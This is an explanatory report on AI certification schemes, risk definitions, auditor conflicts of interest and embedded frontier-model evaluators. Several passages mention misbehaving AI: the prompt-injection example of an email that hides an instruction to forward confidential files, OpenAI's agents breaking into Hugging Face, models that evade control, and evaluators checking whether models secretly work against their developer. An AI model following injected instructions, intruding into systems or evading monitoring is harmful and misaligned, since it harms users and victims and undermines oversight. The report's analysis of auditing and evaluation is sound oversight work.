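On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on the most advanced AI. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. The National Law Review reports that it singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. ISO/IEC 42001 instead leaves each company to identify its own risks.

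| Document | Risks it names | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other risks to health, safety and rights | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic harm through such weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or models that evade control | The developer, in its published framework |
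| White House accord | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking or system access | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No fixed list; an annex suggests goals such as fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and security | The company |

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on key risks and how they might arise, which slightly overstates the disagreement about the most advanced models. The EU Code, the Illinois law and the accord all include chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and models that act outside their permitted bounds. Three American states have adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A core definition of catastrophic AI safety could start from this overlap.

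The four documents overlap on little else. Only the EU Code lists manipulation as a separate risk, and neither the accord's list nor the Illinois definition covers bias. More importantly, none of the four sets a level of risk that every developer must stay below. The Illinois threshold of 50 casualties determines which dangers a developer has to consider, but not how likely such a disaster must be before the developer has to hold a model back. The EU Code requires developers to keep working on a model until its risks are acceptable, but two companies can have different standards for what is acceptable and both comply.

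Dahlsrud found much the same pattern, in which authors share the headings but leave the hard decisions for later. Measurement is likely to be a problem here too. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one evaluator might give it a multiple-choice test in virology, while another might watch novices attempt laboratory work with and without its help. Both would report a result for biological risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

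Standards committees have considered bias and reliability for longer, but they have not produced clear limits. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed more than 500 AI standards and found that contested ideas such as fairness are persistently hard to turn into requirements. ISO and IEC have published technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks, but Schiff notes that documents of this kind often do not set precise numerical thresholds.

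AI auditors will not necessarily disagree as much as ESG rating agencies do. ESG ratings cover everything from forests to executive pay across every industry, while a scheme for catastrophic AI risk would cover a few dangers at a few companies. Auditors with access to the same internal records might also agree more than agencies that rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A scheme to certify "responsible AI" in general would have a problem much closer to that of ESG ratings.

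### Can the definition wait?

Some fields, such as aviation, became safer without first settling on a full definition of safety. Accidents led to requirements that nobody could have written in the 1920s. In 1954 two Comet jets broke up in flight. British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it burst. This pointed to metal fatigue, and the industry changed how it designed and tested aircraft. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Aviation authorities then standardised the phrases that pilots and controllers use for take-off.

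Aviation had at least a core definition of failure, since everyone agreed that a crash was one. Investigators could usually recover the wreckage and work out the cause. The accidents were terrible, but the industry survived them and could learn from them. AI safety only partly meets these conditions.

A committee could reasonably start with a minimal standard for reliability and add requirements as errors come to light. This approach suits reliability best because, if medical software recommends the wrong dose, doctors can recognise the error and engineers can investigate it. It also suits much of security, because a stolen model is plainly a failure, though the owner has to notice the theft.

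People disagree about what counts as a bias failure, and more incidents would not settle that disagreement. For example, American and British rules on selection rates conflict with each other.

Learning from accidents works least well for catastrophic risk, because under a definition like California's, each accident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller events can give some warning. A model that breaks into a computer system without permission may do little damage the first time, and a scheme could require developers to report and investigate such cases. But a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help might give no warning. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so what investigators learn from one may not apply to the next, unlike the lesson about metal fatigue, which applied to later aircraft.

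For these risks, a committee can still refuse to certify what it cannot verify, at least where the law requires a certificate. But even a refusal requires the committee to agree first that loss of control is part of safety. If it leaves that risk out, developers can pass without anyone having examined it, and the certificate will look the same to a customer. The scheme owner could prevent this confusion by listing on every certificate what the auditors did not assess.

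Adopting a definition too early can also do harm. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The danger is at least as great in AI, where a developer could train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer.

Yet *Aggregate Confusion*, which has some of the same authors, recommends that regulators consider a common set of categories and more uniform disclosure by companies. The two positions are compatible, because agencies would have to report their findings under the same headings but could still compete over how to measure them. Investors care about different things, so it may even be useful for agencies to differ somewhat in what they cover and how they weight it, provided investors can see the differences.

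AI certification could adopt the same compromise now, at least for frontier developers. Schemes would use a common list of headings, starting with the dangers that the EU Code, the Illinois law and the accord all cover, and publish a separate result for each heading and the test used. They could revise the tests as often as the science required. A customer comparing the two invented developers would then see either A's score of 30 for internal use or a note that nobody had tested it.

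## What today's AI certificates examine

An AI company can obtain several certificates and audit reports, but none of the main ones establishes that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own, such as issuing refunds or changing files. Companies that sell software to other businesses often add a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service's security controls.

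### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Clauses 4 to 10 set out the management system, and an annex lists *controls*, or measures for reducing risk. ISO/IEC 27001, the common standard for information security, has the same structure, according to the unofficial guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026). Companies already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 will find much of the work familiar.

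A company begins with a *scope statement*, which sets the boundaries of the management system. The company chooses these boundaries itself, so it could include its commercial chatbot and leave out the research group training the next model. It also has to identify its role. A producer develops AI systems and a provider supplies them to others, so a company that trains a model and sells access to it is both.

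The company then carries out two assessments. In the *risk assessment*, it identifies what could go wrong with its AI, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and compares the results with criteria it has set itself. The *impact assessment* covers what a system could do outside the company, to individuals, groups and society, through intended use or foreseeable misuse. A bank that screens job applicants with AI might record the risk of a lawsuit in its risk assessment and the unfair rejection of good applicants in its impact assessment. The company must take the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, offers an eight-step method for the impact assessment, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

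For a frontier developer, the danger of a model helping to build a weapon should come up here as a form of foreseeable misuse, but the standard doesn't prescribe any tests for it.

Next, the company chooses its controls. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine headings, which include data, suppliers, the life cycle of AI systems and information for users. Under one control, the company defines how it will verify and validate its systems, and under another, it plans how to tell users about incidents. The company compares its own controls with this list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which records the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or omitting each Annex A control. A firm that buys a finished model might omit the controls on preparing training data, but a developer that trains its own models could hardly justify doing so.

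Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page correctly notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". No single control in the annex is compulsory, but a company that leaves one out must give a reason that auditors can examine. That reason usually rests on the company's own risk assessment, so a company that underestimates a risk can also justify leaving out the controls that would have reduced it. The company's managers then approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

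### What the auditors look at

The audit has the usual two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's inventory of AI systems and its impact assessments, according to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*. In stage 2, they work mainly from the statement of applicability and look for evidence that the company operates its chosen controls.

According to the unofficial guide, auditors doing the yearly surveillance audits pay special attention to AI systems the company has added since stage 2, and an incident can lead to a special audit. But the company doesn't need an audit before each release.

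The software company Intetics (2026) described its own audit in a press release. It spent four months preparing, wrote 29 policies and procedures, and set up ten registers for governing its AI. During the audit, its engineers had to take the auditor through the full design of a computer vision system and explain how each part worked. An audit can therefore involve much more than reading policies, but an engineer's explanation of a system isn't a test of it, and Intetics had an obvious interest in making the process sound demanding. The press release also promised clients "ethical, explainable, and safe AI solutions by design", which is more than a management system certificate can support.

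### The rules for the auditors

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the first ISO/IEC standard specifically for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies can use it when they assess certifiers.

The final draft that ISO circulated in January 2025 includes rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.

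The certification body also needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement, proportionate to its clients' annual revenue. This covers damage resulting from a client's failure to meet the organisational requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. It isn't product liability insurance, so it would not ordinarily pay for harm merely because a certified company's model turned out to be dangerous.

The certification body must define what its staff need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. They must also understand the technical area, such as language processing or image recognition, and what the client uses it for, such as healthcare or fraud detection. This knowledge can be spread across the audit team, as long as the team as a whole has all of it.

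These requirements are sensible, but the certification body decides how deep the knowledge must go. An audit team could probably satisfy them even if no member had ever tested whether a model can break into a computer network. The length of the audit depends largely on how many people work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount is a rough guide at best for a frontier developer, since a fairly small team can train a model that millions of people use.

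### Which frontier developers hold the certificate

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of the certificate, but gives no worldwide total. A count is harder to obtain because private certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. The total was probably still small in early 2026. ITU described the adoption of formal AI standards as the exception in 2025, and in April 2026 Intetics advertised itself as among the first companies in the world to earn the certificate.

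The developers' own pages show how much the scope can vary.

| Developer | What its page gives as the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as producer and provider | Whether "models" includes those that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | How far the scope reaches into the training of the Gemini models |
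| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Which products, models and activities the system covers |

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives the broadest description of the three. Google's is narrower because it lists products. Google Cloud doesn't mention Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models, although an auditor of the Gemini app might well examine some of DeepMind's work.

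Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to receive one. Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. The announcement describes policies, testing, transparency measures and clear responsibilities, and refers readers to Anthropic's online Trust Center for the certificate itself. ISO published its rules for AI auditors six months after the announcement, so Schellman could not have used the final version in that first audit, though later surveillance audits could have taken it into account.

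Anthropic wrote that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is a fair description of what the standard covers. It also wrote that it hoped the certificate would reassure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". That claim is looser, because an auditor can check procedures much more easily than commitment.

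### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for certification, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

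The main difference between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 is that under AIUC-1, somebody outside the company tests the system. AIUC sends an agent thousands of hostile prompts to see whether the agent misbehaves. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides an instruction to forward confidential files in an email that the agent will read. A company might have an excellent written policy against this and still sell an agent that follows the hidden instruction.

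An accredited audit firm examines the controls around the agent. According to Sensiba (2026), one of these firms, auditors review the company's deployed code, configuration and logs. Schellman (2026), the first firm to receive authorisation, describes its job as collecting evidence, reporting and giving "certification guidance", while AIUC performs the technical tests and issues the certificate. This guidance may only explain the procedure. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would forbid it if it included advice tailored to the client.

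The full AIUC-1 audit takes place once a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests at least every three months. This is an advantage for a product that changes often. If a company replaces the model in its customer-service agent in May, the next round of tests should cover the new version by August. An ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit might be most of a year away and need not include an independent test.

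The accounting firm KPMG recently obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI platform it had built. The certificate does not cover KPMG's use of AI in general. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that the platform had gone through more than 900 technical tests, covering areas such as invented answers, unsafe content, conversations in high-risk fields and prompt injection. Customers can learn little from the number of tests without knowing how many attacks succeeded.

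The scope can be narrow in less obvious ways. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the seller decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. A seller might certify an agent that can only look up orders, while most of its customers use a version that can also issue refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and effects on society. These areas are the closest to concerns about catastrophic risk.

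AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders argue that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents.

### SOC 2 and the accountants' new offering

SOC 2 is older and has little to do with AI as such. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A licensed accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. The result is a detailed report rather than a certificate, and companies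 usually share it only with customers and others who have a business reason to read it. In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. It includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The examination applies to OpenAI's API, through which other companies use its models, and to the business versions of ChatGPT. A hospital could learn from the report whether OpenAI restricts access to patients' data, but not whether the model gives sound medical advice.

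In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). An accountant would give an opinion on the service's controls, and AIUC would test the agent every quarter.

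The combination makes sense because a well-secured service can contain an agent that follows malicious instructions, and a well-behaved agent can run on a service that leaks its users' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering promising but warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells both kinds of audit, so the warning runs somewhat against its commercial interest. The offering mainly addresses risks to businesses that buy and sell AI services. Its announced design does not require auditors to examine whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

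Two other schemes come closer to examining an AI product itself. UL, the American product-safety company, asks applicants for architecture diagrams, source code and data from the field, according to AI CERTs, a training company. UL then reviews documents, watches demonstrations and visits sites. Its certificate lasts three years, with annual checks, and UL can suspend it if the product changes. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with software that a company can run on its own system without an outside auditor. It reports on matters such as fairness and robustness but doesn't set a pass mark.

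### A dangerous model and a valid certificate

Suppose a developer receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March, with all its commercial models in scope, and releases a new model in September. Before the release, its own testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The developer adds filters to block requests to do this, and its managers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

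The auditors visited in March, before the new model existed. If they include it in their sample when they return the next February, they will check roughly the following.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the auditors check | What the developer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (clause 4.3) | Whether the new model falls within the certified activities | It is a commercial model, so it does |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2 and 8.2) | Whether the developer reassessed its risks after a significant change | A dated assessment that includes hacking |
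| Impact assessment (6.1.4 and 8.4) | Whether it considered foreseeable misuse | An account of the harm to people whose computers are attacked |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3 and 8.3) | Whether it chose controls and managers accepted the remaining risk | The filters and the managers' approval |
| Verification and validation (Annex A.6.2.4) | Whether it carried out the tests it had prescribed | Test records, including the worrying result |
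| Monitoring and correction (9.1 and 10.2) | Whether it watches for problems and responds to them | Monitoring records and a procedure for incidents |

The developer passes every check because it found the danger, recorded it, took measures against it and had the right people approve the release. The auditors might think the release reckless, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on an AI system's hacking ability. The certificate can therefore remain valid, and it would accurately describe the developer's management.

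If the developer had instead skipped a test that its own procedures required, or had never considered that customers might use the model for hacking, the auditors should record a nonconformity. The developer would normally still have the chance to correct its procedures before the certification body suspended the certificate. It might do so with a better assessment while continuing to sell the model.

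Auditors have some room to challenge a bad decision. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results. If the developer rated the danger of hacking as low although its own tests had shown it was high, an auditor could argue that the process had failed. The auditor would have to understand the tests and be willing to contradict the client's specialists. The argument also works only when the assessment conflicts with the evidence, so it can't be used against managers who acknowledge a high risk and accept it.

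If criminals later used the model to attack a hospital, the certification body could order a special audit. The auditors might find that the developer had ignored reports of misuse, or that everyone had followed the procedures.

The developer's other credentials might not reveal the problem either. A SOC 2 examination might establish that outsiders can't easily break into the developer's own systems, but it would not test whether the model helps people attack other systems. If the developer submitted an agent built on the model for AIUC-1 certification, testing with hostile prompts might show that the filters are easy to get past, and the developer would have to address that. But tests run with the filters in place would not measure what the model can do once someone has removed them or stolen the model. Proposed audits of frontier developers would examine these questions more directly.

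The table shows what each scheme examines and how often. In the third column, "test" means that someone tries out the system. An auditor reading a report of the company's own testing does not count.

| Scheme | Object examined | Tests of the model itself | Who audits | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI, within a scope it defines | None required of the auditors | A certification body, usually accredited | At least yearly, with recertification every three years |
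| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, as part of the agent | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm that AIUC has accredited examines the controls | Yearly audit, with tests at least every three months |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls over a service's information systems | None | A licensed accounting firm | Usually yearly |
| AICPA and AIUC offering | A service's controls and an AI agent | Yes, as part of the agent | An accounting firm and AIUC | Agent tests every three months |
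| UL's AI certification | An AI product | Demonstrations of the product | UL | Yearly, with a certificate valid for three years |
| AI Verify | An AI system | Yes, using the scheme's software | The company itself, or an outside tester if it chooses | No fixed schedule |

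## How payment affects what auditors report

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report chooses its own auditor and pays the fees. If it dislikes the findings, it can hire another firm next time. Suppose an audit firm charges $100,000 a year and usually keeps a client for six years. If the firm is strict in the first year and the client leaves, it loses the other five years of fees, or $500,000. Auditors can keep the client without lying by accepting a weak explanation or recording a major nonconformity as a minor one, and few outsiders will ever see the evidence.

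Researchers struggle to measure how often payment biases auditors' reports, because they need to know what an honest auditor would have found. Pollution is one of the few subjects where they can find this out, because someone else can measure the same chimney again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. On paper the rules were strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

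Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which they had picked at random for the new system. It made four changes:

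- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

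The other plants stayed under the existing system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, the auditors' figures for airborne particles were largely made up. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and they put 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges measured, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. A reading just under the limit suited both auditors and plants, because it was easy to make up and unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

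The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the experiment.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The effect's size depends partly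 on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment shows that the package worked but not which part did. Two comparisons that were not randomised give weaker evidence about the separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system and stayed roughly level at the others, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after the colleges had checked one of their clients in that system. The experiment could not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool.

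Honest reports had consequences in Gujarat because they went to a government regulator that could close the plant. An AI developer that gets a bad report from a voluntary evaluator may face only embarrassment, so more honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of plants in Gujarat.

### Factory audits in 66 countries

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions. In 2012 an audit firm certified a factory in Pakistan, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

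*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed audits by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms. Human Rights Watch gives the sample as 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2006. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when it had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

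These are correlations, and no one recounted the violations. A supplier that pays for its own audit may run a better factory, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time the same auditor returns. But some auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in a separate email. That makes it easier to believe that some auditors leave out violations they found.

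The researchers also offer a more innocent explanation for the effect of earlier visits. An auditor who knows a factory tends to recheck what they checked last time and gradually comes to see things as its managers do, while a newcomer notices other things.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) found that auditors with more training in auditing reported significantly more violations, but those with higher degrees did not. This could matter for AI, where companies compete for people with doctorates, because skill in building models may not be enough to make someone good at checking what a company says about its models.

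### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR, the best-known evaluator of frontier models, is a non-profit that relies mainly on donations. It says its practice has been to charge developers nothing for evaluations but to accept free access and computing credits. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

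Free credits don't make anyone at METR richer, so they are less worrying than a fee, but they give the developer some control over how thorough an investigation can be. Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the developer to give it access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want to be invited back. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information could appear in it.

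Auditors can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, based partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

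This is a fair criticism of METR's independence, and the factory study suggests that familiarity can matter even without payment. It is weaker as a prediction of what METR will publish, since the Hugging Face investigation revealed how large the attack was, which OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted. The field is also small, and excluding everyone with friends at a frontier developer might leave few people who could do the work.

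Commercial evaluators have the usual conflict of interest, because the companies they evaluate pay them. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is so large that it could easily afford to lose the contract, but the managers responsible for the contract might be more reluctant to lose it.

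An auditor may have more money at stake than its fee. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organisations that now evaluate OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might be bought by the company it evaluates has a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with it than one that expects a few more contracts.

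### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the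 message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to their raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

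Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both accounts therefore link the dismissals to contact with such an organisation, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published its evidence, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

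Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may not know what they can safely tell an evaluator, so the cautious choice is to say less. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back, and it included METR among the evaluators it announced in November.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in the negotiations that followed, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

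Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters report. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on separate projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

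Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand these rights after the review. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also requires evaluators to be independent, which means they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture can meet this requirement because of its size, but a small firm with Anthropic as its main customer could not.

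OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

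Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a developer can limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not whether it was important.

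*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also asked that assessors give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is normal for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit if it became public too soon, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, chiefly because it gives assessors narrow access. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, an employee with bad news might well hesitate to ask for approval. OpenAI replied that assessors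 can ask to speak with other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. OpenAI's short engagements make this dependence worse, because an evaluator with a six-week pilot has to think about renewal almost from the first day.

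### What would reduce the conflict

The White House accord that both companies signed calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that it doesn't define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. The evidence from Gujarat and the factory audits supports some remedies better than others.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from a central pool | Part of the Gujarat package, with no separate estimate | Somebody has to run the pool and set the fees |
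| Random assignment | Part of the Gujarat package, with no separate estimate | Few qualified evaluators, with different specialities |
| Repeat checks | Part of the package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | Doubles the number of outsiders who need access |
| Bonus for accuracy | Fairly good signs of a separate effect, though not randomised | Needs a correct answer to compare with |
| Mandatory rotation | Gujarat's limit of three years did not prevent false reports, but returning factory auditors reported fewer violations | New evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems |
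| Ban on fees tied to a favourable result | Flat fees were part of the Gujarat package | The client can still reward a good result by rehiring |

Paying auditors from a central pool has the most political support. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into one, partly because bond sellers could shop for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Yet Duflo and colleagues argue that a pool would do little by itself, because plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones. Similarly, if Anthropic and OpenAI paid into a fund but kept choosing their own evaluators, an evaluator would still gain from being easy to work with.

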